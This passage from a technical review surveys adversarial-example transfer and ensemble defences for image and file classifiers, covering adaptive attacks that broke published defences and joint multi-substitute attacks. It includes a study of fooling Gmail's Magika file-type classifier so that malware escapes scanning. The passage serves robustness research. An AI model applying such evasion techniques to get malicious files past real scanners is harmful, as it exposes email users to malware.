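Across all 2,346 pairs, the correlation between a pair's score and its error reduction was −0.32. That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, though Hwang and colleagues call the correlation strong. Their score predicted error reduction better than the distance between decision boundaries, the measure Tramèr and colleagues had used on small networks. Boundary distance predicted error reduction poorly on eight of the large networks, and in wider tests the method for measuring it often failed to converge.

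So the study links low transfer to slightly better accuracy on ordinary images. It doesn't show that an ensemble with low transfer scores resists an attack on all its members, because Hwang and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

### Satellite images, reactors and hand-made features

Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend the comparison to other kinds of model. They also often find that attacks transfer poorly between designs, but none of them isolates the effect of architecture.

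*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studies six models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place and map how the land cover has changed. Two of the models extract features from the images with convolutional encoders, two with transformer encoders, and two with state-space encoders, which scan the image as a sequence. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi attacked the models using PGD with a budget of 2/255 on each image and measured success as the relative drop in a standard accuracy score.

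On average, attacks succeeded 88.11% of the time on the model they were made on and 4.43% of the time on the other five. The highest transfer rate was 26.59%, from one transformer model to another that shares its encoder, and the rate in the opposite direction was 12.76%. Attacks transferred between the two state-space models, whose encoders are related, at rates of 10% to 12%.

But attacks transferred between the two convolutional models, whose encoders differ, at rates of only 0.62% and 1.05%. The average between models from different families, calculated from the published matrix, was 2.9%. Having the same or a closely related encoder therefore predicted transfer better than belonging to the same family. The small budget probably lowered all of these rates. Yu and colleagues did not compare two copies of one model with different seeds, and they warn against treating weak transfer as security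 because they didn't try attacks designed to transfer better.

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, tested four designs of neural operator, a type of network that imitates a physics simulation with a fraction of the computation. The networks used 102 measured inputs to predict pressure and flow in a type of heat exchanger relevant to advanced reactors. The attacker could replace one input with a value within one standard deviation of that input's average. An attack succeeded if it changed the predicted field by more than 30%.

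Transfer rates between designs ranged from 2% to 36%, and Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses are mostly specific to an architecture. This holds for S-DeepONet, which contains a recurrent network. Attacks made on it succeeded 83.0% of the time against S-DeepONet itself and at most 6.4% of the time against the other designs. But attacks made on NOMAD, another of the designs, succeeded more often against S-DeepONet (36.4%) than against NOMAD itself (9.1%). The samples were also tiny, as the NOMAD percentages would fit a total of just 11 attacks.

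Roy and colleagues suggest ensembles of different operators as a defence, but they did not test one, and their other results give reason to doubt it would work. On three of the four designs, every successful single-input attack changed either the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature, and on the fourth, 79% did. They also prove that a model that matches both the physical system's outputs and their rates of change closely enough must inherit the system's sensitivities. If a false temperature reading misleads one such model because the real flow depends on temperature, it will mislead the others too, whatever their design.

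The classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* relied on hand-made features that count how often edges run in each direction within small cells of the image. Attacks computed on a VGG-16, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% in relative terms, even though such coarse counting might be expected to remove small perturbations.

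The size of these drops is hard to interpret. The four classical classifiers were already weak, with cross-validation accuracies between 23% and 41% on CIFAR-10. The experimenters also trained the final classifiers on all the original images and attacked those same images, so part of the drop may come from disturbing memorised examples. The result is still evidence against hand-made features as a reliable defence. The one-step attack also did more damage than PGD to every classical classifier, possibly because PGD fits its perturbations too closely to the source network. If so, a table based on PGD alone would understate transfer between very different models.

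### A file classifier in Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a convolutional network that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. Gmail used Magika to send attachments to the right malware scanner, so an attacker who disguised a file's type could get malware past the scanners. Google had published the model's parameters, which made a white-box attack possible. Changing ten bytes fooled Magika in about 90% of cases.

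The researchers then asked how much protection Google would gain by keeping a different version of the model private. When the private model differed only in its random seed and data order, attacks that were made on one substitute and changed ten bytes still succeeded 35% of the time. Using a different architecture reduced transfer further. However, the architectures differed only in depth, filter size and layer width, so this experiment is closer to the early comparisons of similar convolutional networks than to a test of different architecture families.

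Changing which bytes the private model read also reduced transfer considerably, as long as the attacker used only one substitute. Scrambling the input with one round of the AES cipher under a secret key was the most effective change. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitutes with other keys and attacked them all together had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. One round had little effect on the model's ordinary accuracy, and Google has deployed the defence.

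Changing the input limited transfer more than changing the network did, as Ravikumar and colleagues also found with coarsely rounded pixels. But the protection depends on secrecy, because an attacker who knows the key and the parameters can still attack the scrambled model directly. An ensemble of models with different keys would have the same problem if all the keys became known.

### Predicting transfer from similarity

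If similar networks share weaknesses, a defender might predict how well attacks transfer between two networks from a measure of their similarity, without running every attack. The score that Hwang and colleagues use can't serve this purpose, because it is itself a transfer rate and requires running the attacks. The main candidates are the similarity of the networks' gradients and that of their internal representations, meaning the signals that an input produces inside each network.

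Nasr and colleagues tested whether similar gradients help to cause transfer by fine-tuning the public version of Magika with a penalty on the cosine similarity between its gradients and those of the private version. This reduced transfer from the public model without much effect on its accuracy, which is good evidence that they do. But the protection weakened once the attacker fine-tuned more substitutes in the same way and attacked them together. The similarity between one public model and one private model is therefore a poor guide to how well an attacker who can train other models will succeed.

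Similarity between networks' representations is a less direct guide to attack transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* proposes choosing some substitute models whose representations closely match the target's and others whose representations match poorly, to cover more of the possible attacks. This is a sensible way to plan a test, but low similarity can't rule out high transfer, since networks with different internal workings may still compute the same function.

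Representations matter more when the attacker manipulates a network's internal signals instead of its input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that such attacks generally failed on other models, but could transfer between models that process both images and text if their representations were sufficiently aligned. When the attacker can only change the image, how the outputs respond to the pixels matters more than the representations.

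### From single-source rates to a joint attack

Suppose an ensemble picks one of five members at random for each input, and an attacker knows only one of them but can always fool it. At the approximate transfer rates for ResNet-50, the attack would succeed about 75% of the time if the members differed only in their seeds, and 41% of the time if they differed in training regime. At the average transfer rate across the 69 architectures, it would succeed 32% of the time. Changing the training regime would provide most of the protection, and changing the architecture would add some more.

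The same rates give only a lower limit on how often an attacker who knows every member can succeed. If an attack on A always fools A, and 26% of the resulting images also fool B, then at least 26% of the images have a perturbation that fools both. The transfer rate from B to A gives a second lower limit, and the higher of the two is more informative. The true share can be far above both, as the joint attack by Xu and colleagues showed.

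Pairwise rates are even less informative about larger ensembles. Suppose attacks on network A fool network B on 15% of images and network C on 15%. The share of images that fool all three could be anywhere from 0%, if B and C are fooled by different images, to 15%, if they are fooled by the same ones. Researchers would have to report how many members each attacked image fools to tell these cases apart.

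These transfer rates usually count any wrong answer, but fooling a majority vote takes matching wrong answers. Hwang and colleagues found that pairs with higher transfer also tended to make the same mistakes, so transfer gives some indication of how vulnerable a vote is, but it isn't a substitute for attacking the vote itself.

The Magika experiments show that a joint attack can find weaknesses that a single-source attack misses. Nasr and colleagues trained several substitute models with different seeds, averaged their losses and looked for byte changes that fooled all the models. They then tested these changes on a private model that the attack had not used. Using two substitutes instead of one improved transfer substantially, and with many substitutes the success rate approached that of attacking the private model directly.

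The original rate of 35% therefore reflected how poorly one substitute revealed the models' shared weaknesses. Attacks using substitutes with varied depths and layer widths also succeeded more often than attacks from a single model, and training up to 4,096 substitutes with different choices of input bytes could raise the success rate above 90%. Variety among models can help the attacker as well as the defender, since a perturbation that fools many different substitutes is more likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen.

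## Identical architectures trained to fail differently

Most comparisons test mixed ensembles against a weak baseline of independently trained copies of one network. A defender who wants to keep one architecture can do better by training the copies together, with an extra loss term that penalises shared weaknesses. Researchers proposed four such methods between 2019 and 2021 and tested all of them on ensembles of ResNet-20, a small residual network. These tests show how diverse an ensemble of one architecture can become through training alone.

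### Giving each member its own wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training. A classifier outputs one probability per class. For each training image, ADP takes the probabilities that a member gives to the wrong classes and rescales them into a vector of length one. Three such vectors span a solid whose volume is 0 if two of them point the same way and 1 if all three are at right angles. With D as the square of that volume, training minimises

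sum of the members' cross-entropy losses − αH − β log D

Here H is the entropy of the averaged output, which is higher when the ensemble spreads its probability over more classes. The main experiments used α = 2 and β = 0.5. The entropy term is necessary because cross-entropy pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, which would leave no probability on the wrong classes for the diversity term to distribute differently across members. In the ideal solution for three members and ten classes, each member divides its leftover probability among three wrong classes that no other member uses. On a photograph of a dog, one member might give some probability to car, frog and ship, and another to plane, truck and cat.

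A perturbation should then push the members towards different wrong answers, so no single wrong class easily gets the highest average score. But the loss doesn't prevent one perturbation from fooling every member in a different way, which would defeat a defense that picks one member at random.

The first results looked good. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble's error rate was 6.56%, slightly below the 6.78% of independently trained copies. Under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.01 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), its accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for the copies.

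### From 48% to zero

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same ensemble again, using the released model weights and the same budget. They suspected that the original attacks had stopped too early. Pang and colleagues had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so the steps added up to exactly the budget, as in the early experiments by Strauss and colleagues. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel that started at the wrong end of its permitted range could get back to its original value but no further.

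In the table, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble, budget 0.01 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated boundary attacks | 0% |

The boundary attack works in the opposite direction from PGD, starting from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moving along the decision boundary towards the original. Before trying it, the attackers had already removed nearly half of the apparent robustness just by enlarging the steps.

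In the original results, the ADP ensemble scored 31.0% under a ten-step attack with a budget of 0.02, while an adversarially trained ensemble scored 27.8%. This was a warning sign, because a method that never trains on adversarial examples is unlikely to be more robust than one that does.

Tramèr and colleagues also broke two ensembles that relied on other kinds of diversity. In one, each member learned a different way of sorting the classes into two groups. Their attack reduced its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%. The other took a majority vote among networks with different numerical precision, and its robust accuracy fell to 1.5% at the same budget.

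### Separating gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to shrink the shared adversarial subspace more directly. For every pair of members a and b, they computed the cosine between the members' loss gradients at the image. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

where the sum runs over all pairs. It is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine, so training concentrates on the members that are most alike. They added half of this term to the members' average cross-entropy loss. They also replaced the usual activation function, which gave the gradients too many zeros to train on, and added noisy copies of the training images so that the gradients would separate around each image too.

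For a small convolutional design, they repeated the 2017 count of orthogonal adversarial directions, adapted to the maximum norm. The GAL ensemble had fewer such directions than an ordinary one at all three budgets they tried. This is relevant evidence, but the count uses the gradient at the image, which GAL changes in training, so it could miss adversarial examples in other directions.

### Separating fragile features

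Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, worked with fragile features instead of gradients. Their method starts from ordinarily trained members. At each step it takes two training images, say a dog and a cat, and one member A. It then looks for an image close to the dog that produces nearly the same signals as the cat in one of A's layers:

x′ = the z that minimises ‖A(z) − A(cat)‖², subject to ‖z − dog‖ ≤ ε

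Here A( ) stands for the signals in that layer, and the second norm is the maximum norm. The resulting image x′ still looks like a dog, but A should classify it as a cat, because the perturbation consists of fragile features that A associates with cats. All the other members then train on x′ with the label "dog", so they learn not to rely on those features. Every member takes a turn as A, and the method picks a new layer at random in each pass through the data.

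This resembles adversarial training, except that each member trains on perturbations made against the others. A member can keep some fragile features of its own, which helps it stay accurate on ordinary images.

DVERGE nearly stopped adversarial examples from transferring between members. With three members and a perturbation budget of 0.03, PGD examples made on one member fooled another only 3–6% of the time, compared with 60–70% under ADP and over 80% between two of the GAL members. Hwang and colleagues found an average of about 15% between different architectures at a similar budget. The datasets differ, but the results suggest that training can reduce transfer between networks of one architecture at least as much as using different architectures does.

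The next table gives the percentage robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack that runs 50 steps of PGD on the whole ensemble. Each cell lists the results for three, five and eight members.

| Training | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 93.9 / 93.9 / 94.4 | 1.1 / 1.8 / 2.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
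| ADP | 92.8 / 93.2 / 93.4 | 9.3 / 11.2 / 12.7 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 4.9 | 0 / 0.1 / 2.5 | 0 / 0 / 0.8 |
| GAL | 88.3 / 91.1 / 92.4 | 9.3 / 32.2 / 38.8 | 0.3 / 7.1 / 9.4 | 0 / 0.5 / 0.9 | 0 / 0.1 / 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 / 91.9 / 91.1 | 37.4 / 47.7 / 56.5 | 10.2 / 19.0 / 26.3 | 2.2 / 5.2 / 10.7 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 / 78.6 / 79.4 | 69.1 / 69.6 / 70.9 | 59.2 / 59.5 / 60.8 | 48.2 / 48.5 / 48.9 | 26.1 / 26.2 / 26.6 |
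| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4 / 83.4 / 85.0 | 71.4 / 73.2 / 72.3 | 59.1 / 59.2 / 57.8 | 44.1 / 42.2 / 40.8 | 19.8 / 17.2 / 14.8 |

At a budget of 0.01, DVERGE made a large difference, and adding members helped. By 0.05, every ensemble without adversarial training was below 1%.

The three-member DVERGE ensemble shows that attacks can rarely transfer between members and still defeat the ensemble. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, at most about 6% of attacks on one member fooled another, yet attacking the whole ensemble reduced its robust accuracy to 2.2%. Because the ensemble averages its members' predictions, the attack did not have to fool all three. But even when it completely fooled one, it still had to remove much of the others' confidence in the right answer.

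Compared with independent training, DVERGE lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 2–3 percentage points, while adversarial training lowered it by 15–17. Combining the two methods recovered some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but at perturbation budgets of 0.03 and above, the combination was less robust to white-box attacks than adversarial training alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network has limited capacity, so learning varied fragile features leaves less room for robust ones.

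### When the attacker lacks the parameters

Yang and colleagues designed DVERGE mainly to resist transferred attacks, and it did better against them. They used ordinary substitute ensembles to make 30 adversarial versions of each image, and counted the defence as successful only if it classified all 30 correctly. At a budget of 0.03, DVERGE had a robust accuracy of 51.0% with three members, 55.0% with five and 65.0% with eight. GAL's accuracy fell from 39.8% to 21.7% as the ensemble grew, and ADP's was zero at every size.

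An attacker who trains substitute models with the same defence does much better. The DVERGE ensembles then scored 23.8%, 26.7% and 32.0%, so roughly half of the protection depended on the attacker not knowing or not copying the training method.

The transferred attacks also revealed a symptom of gradient masking in ADP. At a budget of 0.02, the eight-member ADP ensemble scored 4.9% under the white-box attack but only 0.4% under attacks made on other networks, even though the white-box attacker had more knowledge. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, argue that because of gradient masking, every defence needs both white-box and black-box tests. They ran black-box attacks on nine recent defences, including ADP, and found that seven improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network.

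### Why misaligned gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) explains GAL's weakness theoretically. A gradient describes the loss only at a single point. If the loss is sharply curved, two members' gradients can be orthogonal at the image even though their decision boundaries are very close. So training must also make the members smooth. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance.

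Take two β-smooth models whose gradients are never longer than B. The probability that a perturbation makes both models switch from the correct class to the attacker's chosen class is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, m is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen class, and S is the largest cosine between their gradients at any input. The bound applies only while the denominator is positive, and so only to small budgets.

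The square root appears because, when two gradients are at an angle, any direction the attacker picks is at least half that angle away from one of them. Making identical gradients orthogonal lowers the square root from 1 to 0.71 but shrinks the term that contains it by only about 15%. If β is large, βε² can still reduce the denominator to zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker found the perturbation, so the bound covers joint attacks as well as single-source ones. But S, B and β are worst cases over all possible inputs, and for a real network the bound is probably too loose to be a useful certificate.

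*TRS* also proves a lower bound showing that smooth models with similar gradients must share many adversarial examples. Smoothness makes a model's gradients at an image a better guide to how it behaves on nearby images, but it doesn't make models diverse, so two identical smooth models still share every weakness.

The transferability reduced smooth (TRS) training method follows from this argument. For each pair of members, it adds two terms to the usual loss:

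λ₁ |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ₂ max (‖g₁(x̂)‖ + ‖g₂(x̂)‖)

The first term is smallest when the gradients are orthogonal. GAL uses the cosine without the absolute value, so it rewards opposite gradients, which could make a pair of members contradict each other. For the second term, the method searches a small neighbourhood of the image for the point x̂ where the two losses are steepest, then trains the members to make both losses flatter there.

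| CIFAR-10 ensemble trained with | One-step attack, budget 0.04 | 50-step PGD, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned gradients only | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Smoothness only | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Both | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The first row shows that gradient alignment can be misleading. The ensemble had the highest robust accuracy of the three under a single large step, but zero under PGD with half the perturbation budget.

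Smoothness alone accounts for most of the 15.1%. It makes each member harder to fool and would help a single network too, which matters for the comparison with mixed architectures. Misaligned gradients added 4.4 points on MNIST but only 1.3 on CIFAR-10. DVERGE may also owe part of its success to making individual members more robust. When Yang and colleagues used one fixed layer throughout training, deep layers gave lower transfer between members, but an early layer made the individual members more robust. Under white-box attack at a budget of 0.01, the ensemble trained on the early layer scored 39.3%, compared with 31.0% for one trained on a late layer.

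At that budget, TRS reached robust accuracy of 50.5% under 50-step PGD, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE. Extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered these figures only to 50.2% and 35.7%, so the error that inflated ADP's results does not explain them. However, the evaluations did not include the kind of attack that Ravikumar and colleagues found more effective, which rebalances the members' gradients.

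*TRS* reports that its method reached 86.7% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary ensemble and 91.9% for DVERGE, but describes the loss as negligible. Each pass through the training data also took nearly four times as long as with DVERGE. Adding TRS to adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.02 only from 76.1% to 76.6%, among images that each ensemble had classified correctly before the attack.

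### More members, no more robustness

Another way to make identical networks differ is to transform their inputs. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studied a defence with 72 members, each trained on images transformed in a different way. It separated reversible transformations, such as flips, shifts and rotations, from irreversible ones, such as compression, blurring and added noise.

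With reversible transformations, PGD examples made on one member transferred to others at an average rate of 59.71%, and attacking a single member reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. Turning an image upside down evidently does not give a network very different weaknesses. With irreversible transformations, accuracy under PGD was around 50% regardless of the combination rule and changed little with the number of members. Liao and colleagues conclude that the robustness came from the transformations rather than the ensemble. They used only transferred attacks in the irreversible case, because a perturbation computed on the transformed image cannot be mapped exactly back to the original, so the 50% figure may overstate the ensemble's robustness.

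DVERGE did gain from extra members, probably because it trains each member on perturbations made against all the others. The transformed networks were trained separately, with nothing to keep a new member from sharing the existing members' weaknesses.

### The same training on a mixed ensemble

Kariyappa and Qureshi came close to directly comparing diversity training with mixed architectures. They trained an ensemble of five ResNet-20s and a mixed ensemble of two residual networks of different depths and three plain convolutional networks, two of which had the same design. They attacked each ensemble using substitute networks with the same architectures as its members. The table gives the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any of five attacks with perturbations of up to 0.03, with accuracy on unattacked images in brackets.

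| Training | Five ResNet-20s | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.6% (88.9%) | 10.6% (89.7%) |
| GAL | 50.0% (84.0%) | 42.4% (88.2%) |
| Adversarial examples from a fixed model | 65.9% (87.9%) | 66.9% (87.4%) |
| Both | 71.3% (84.7%) | 69.2% (86.4%) |

Under ordinary training, mixing architectures raised robustness by 2 points, while training identical networks with GAL raised it by 41. With GAL, the mixed ensemble was less robust than the identical one but lost less accuracy on ordinary images. In the last two rows, the two kinds of ensemble are within about 2 points of each other.

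These results suggest that training matters more than architecture, but only for small convolutional networks and transferred attacks. GAL's protection also proved much weaker once attackers had the parameters, so the 50.0% is weak evidence of how an ensemble would withstand a joint attack. The comparison remains open for the stronger methods, because *DVERGE* and *TRS* report results only for ensembles of ResNet-20s. Both methods could be applied to mixed architectures, since DVERGE's altered images and TRS's gradients have the same dimensions as the input, whatever the network. A fairer test would use one of these methods to train a residual network together with a vision transformer, train two residual networks in the same way, and run the same joint attack on both pairs.

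## Ensembles whose members are individually robust

A defender can also strengthen an ensemble by hardening each member so that it is more difficult to fool on its own. Adversarial training does this, and so does limiting how sharply a network responds to small changes in its input. The experiments suggest that networks hardened in the same way become more alike and share more of their remaining weaknesses, although a difference in architecture family still reduces transfer between hardened networks about as much as between ordinary ones.

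### Smoother networks, more transfer

*LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) studied networks whose outputs change less when their inputs change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. Each layer of a neural network has a maximum factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, and the product of these factors across the layers is an upper limit on L for the whole network. The researchers clipped this factor during training, usually to 1, which prevents a clipped layer from amplifying a perturbation.

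Tighter clipping made each ResNet-18 more robust on CIFAR-10, but adversarial examples transferred more often among three networks trained this way. The transfer rate counts only attacks that fooled the source network. Because clipped networks are fooled less often, the rate can rise even if the number of images that fool both source and target does not.

A short proposition supports the finding. Let R_F and R_G be the average losses of two networks, and let x′ be an adversarial image made on F by moving x a distance of at most ε. If both losses are L-Lipschitz, then

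|R_F(x′) − R_G(x′)| ≤ 2Lε + |R_F(x) − R_G(x)|

The perturbation can change either loss by at most Lε, so it can widen the gap between them by at most 2Lε. If the two losses start out equal and ε is 0.05, they can differ by up to 1 on the attacked image when L is 10, but by at most 0.1 when L is 1. Intuitively, an attack that raises one smooth network's loss is likely to raise the other's by a similar amount.

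The inequality doesn't prove that transfer increases, because a small L keeps the two losses close by limiting how much either can rise. With L at 1 in the example, the attack could raise either loss by no more than 0.05, which would seldom fool either model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call the link between smoothness and transfer a conjecture, and the measured transfer rates are better evidence for it than the inequality.

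Clipping is also less effective in standard networks because they contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. When the convolutional layers can no longer amplify a signal, the normalization layers tend to amplify it instead. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports that clipping raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD only from 22.2% to 24.5%. Removing the normalization layers as well raised it to 41.4%, but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 94.8% to 92.1%.

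### Making layers respond to different directions

The LOTOS training method keeps the clipping and tries to undo its effect on transfer. Let A and B be corresponding layers of two networks. Let v be the input direction that A stretches most and w the direction that B stretches most, both of length one. The method adds this penalty to the training loss:

max(0, ‖Aw‖ − m) + max(0, ‖Bv‖ − m)

The number m sets how much one layer may stretch the other's most sensitive direction without a penalty. If m is 0, the penalty disappears only when each layer maps the other's most sensitive direction to zero. Most experiments used a much milder setting, with m at 0.8 and the clipping limit at 1. Lower values reduced transfer further but made the individual networks less accurate and less robust.

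Penalising one direction per layer is enough, even though each layer acts on thousands. Using 15 instead lowered transfer by less than a percentage point. For a simplified convolutional layer with one channel, the researchers proved that if A barely responds to w, its response to the directions that B stretches almost as much as w is also limited. When they replaced v and w with random directions, transfer stayed close to its level with clipping alone, so the reduction comes from separating the sensitive directions, not just from adding another term to the loss.

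The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under black-box attacks. The attacker ran 50 steps of PGD on separately trained ResNet-18s, half of them unmodified and half clipped, and used the resulting images to attack the ensembles. These ensembles had no normalization layers.

| Training | One network | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Clipped | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
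| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Adding eight more ordinary networks gained less than a point, and adding eight more clipped networks gained only slightly more. Only the LOTOS ensemble improved substantially with size, which is good evidence that its members failed on different perturbations.

Accuracy depended heavily on the attacker's substitute network, which the averages don't show. Against attacks made on unmodified networks, an ensemble of three clipped networks kept 39.0% accuracy and an ensemble of three LOTOS networks kept 43.8%. When the attacker clipped the substitute too, those figures fell to 13.9% and 20.5%, while an unmodified ensemble kept 13.6%. Clipping alone therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who also clipped, while LOTOS kept an advantage of about 7 points.

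Even that may be optimistic, because each attack came from a single substitute that had not gone through LOTOS training, and the researchers did not attack all members of an ensemble jointly. An earlier DVERGE ensemble had almost no robustness to a joint attack, even though attacks transferred poorly between its members. The gain was also much smaller in networks that kept their normalization layers, where three LOTOS networks scored 36.3% and three clipped ones 35.2%.

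### A mixed ensemble with only its first layers separated

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also trained a mixed ensemble of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DLA (deep layer aggregation) network, a convolutional design that repeatedly merges the outputs of shallow and deep layers. The networks' deeper layers don't correspond to one another, so there is no natural way to compare their most sensitive directions. But every first layer receives the same image, so LOTOS can still separate the first layers' most sensitive directions.

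Separating only the first layers had worked nearly as well as separating all of them in an ensemble of ResNet-18s, so being limited to the first layers is a fairly small handicap. In the mixed ensemble, separating the first layers also reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between networks, and the individual networks kept most of the robustness they had gained from clipping. Transfer fell further in an ensemble of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, both without normalization layers. That test left out DLA networks because they can't be trained without those layers.

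The experiment shows that LOTOS can help a mixed ensemble, but not whether mixing architectures helps, because it compares the mixed ensemble only with versions of itself trained without the penalty. A fair test would compare it with three ResNet-18s that have only their first layers separated, and would report how often each whole ensemble withstood an attack. The published results for the mixed ensemble cover only the accuracy of individual members and the transfer of attacks between them. Even a fair test would provide little evidence about pairing a convolutional network with a transformer, because all the architectures are convolutional.

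### Do robust networks learn the same features?

Adversarial training might also reduce the benefit of mixing architectures by limiting what a network can learn. A network that must withstand perturbations can't rely much on fragile features, so different architectures may learn the same robust ones. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) supports this idea, finding that the more robust networks were, the more similar their internal representations became, even when their architectures differed.

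Jones (2022) explains in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* that the usual measures can overstate this similarity. Suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails. Both respond to nearly every photograph of a cat, so these measures rate them as similar although they use different features. Across nine ImageNet architectures, the average similarity on ordinary photographs was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

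The researchers separated the features using image inversion. They started from a photograph of another class, such as a toucan, and altered it until a network's last internal layer responded as it did to the cat. For the network that relies on tails, this would produce a toucan with a cat's tail. That image would not activate the other network's ear detector, which would reveal the difference between the two. Ordinary networks were much less alike on inverted images, but similarity still rose with robustness.

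*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison using only convolutional networks, with four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four reliably rose with robustness when the networks received ordinary images.

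With inverted images, similarity rose on all three datasets. This probably explains why *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) found convergence on CIFAR-10 when it compared adversarially trained ResNets and VGG networks using essentially the same inversion technique.

The networks' predictions did not converge in the same way. Klabunde and colleagues found that more robust networks agreed with each other less often on ordinary images, whereas nearly interchangeable networks should give the same answers. Part of this drop comes from lower accuracy, which left more errors to disagree about. The most robust ResNet-50 classified 62.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one. Relative to the range that the networks' accuracies allowed, agreement rose a little but still fell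 well short of the maximum.

Networks with similar representations can still make different predictions because their last layers can differ. The earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers, and the last layer divides the space of such lists into classes. Two networks can produce nearly the same list for a photograph of a husky, yet one last layer puts it just inside "husky" and the other just inside "wolf". To test this explanation, Klabunde and colleagues removed the last layers of their most robust networks and trained new last layers on the same representations. The retrained networks' predictions agreed more often than those of the original robust networks or of ordinary networks, except in pairs that included a ResNet-18. The retrained networks lost some accuracy and robustness.

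Klabunde and colleagues found that robust networks agreed more often about inverted images, even as they agreed less about ordinary ones. The results on inverted images are more worrying for an ensemble, because they imply that changes that shift one robust network's representation tend to shift another's. DVERGE creates its training perturbations by the same inversion, but limits their size. Differences between the last layers may still help a majority vote, because members that are fooled together could choose different wrong classes. Klabunde and colleagues did not measure adversarial transfer, though, so their work can only suggest what an attack would do.

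### Attacks made on hardened networks

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, measured transfer directly. It applied adversarial training to 36 ImageNet architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, then made adversarial examples on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones. The attack used momentum and averaged gradients over progressively brighter versions of the image, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

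When both networks were trained normally, the targets classified an average of 32.9% of the attacked images correctly. When both were adversarially trained, the average was 13.2%. The adversarially trained targets were also less accurate on unattacked images (64.3%, against 78.3% for the normally trained ones), but that explains only part of the difference. The averages below, calculated from the paper's full results, separate the two architecture families.

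| Attack made on → tried on | Both ordinary | Both adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| Transformer → convolutional | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| Transformer → transformer | 33.9% | 6.9% |
| Convolutional → transformer | 52.4% | 19.3% |

(The paper's text gives 11.95% for hardened transformers, which conflicts with the 6.9% in its full results.)

The benefit of changing family largely remained when both networks were hardened. Convolutional targets kept 13.8 points more accuracy when the attack came from a transformer instead of another convolutional network, and 14.8 points more when both networks were hardened. For transformer targets, the benefit fell from 18.5 points to 12.4. Those two figures come from a single transformer target, so the decline may not be general.

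But hardening raised transfer so much that two hardened networks from different families shared about as many weaknesses as two ordinary networks from the same family, or more. Under transferred attacks, convolutional targets kept 37% of their original accuracy in the hardened, different-family pairs and 35% in the ordinary, same-family pairs. The transformer target kept 28% and 40%, respectively.

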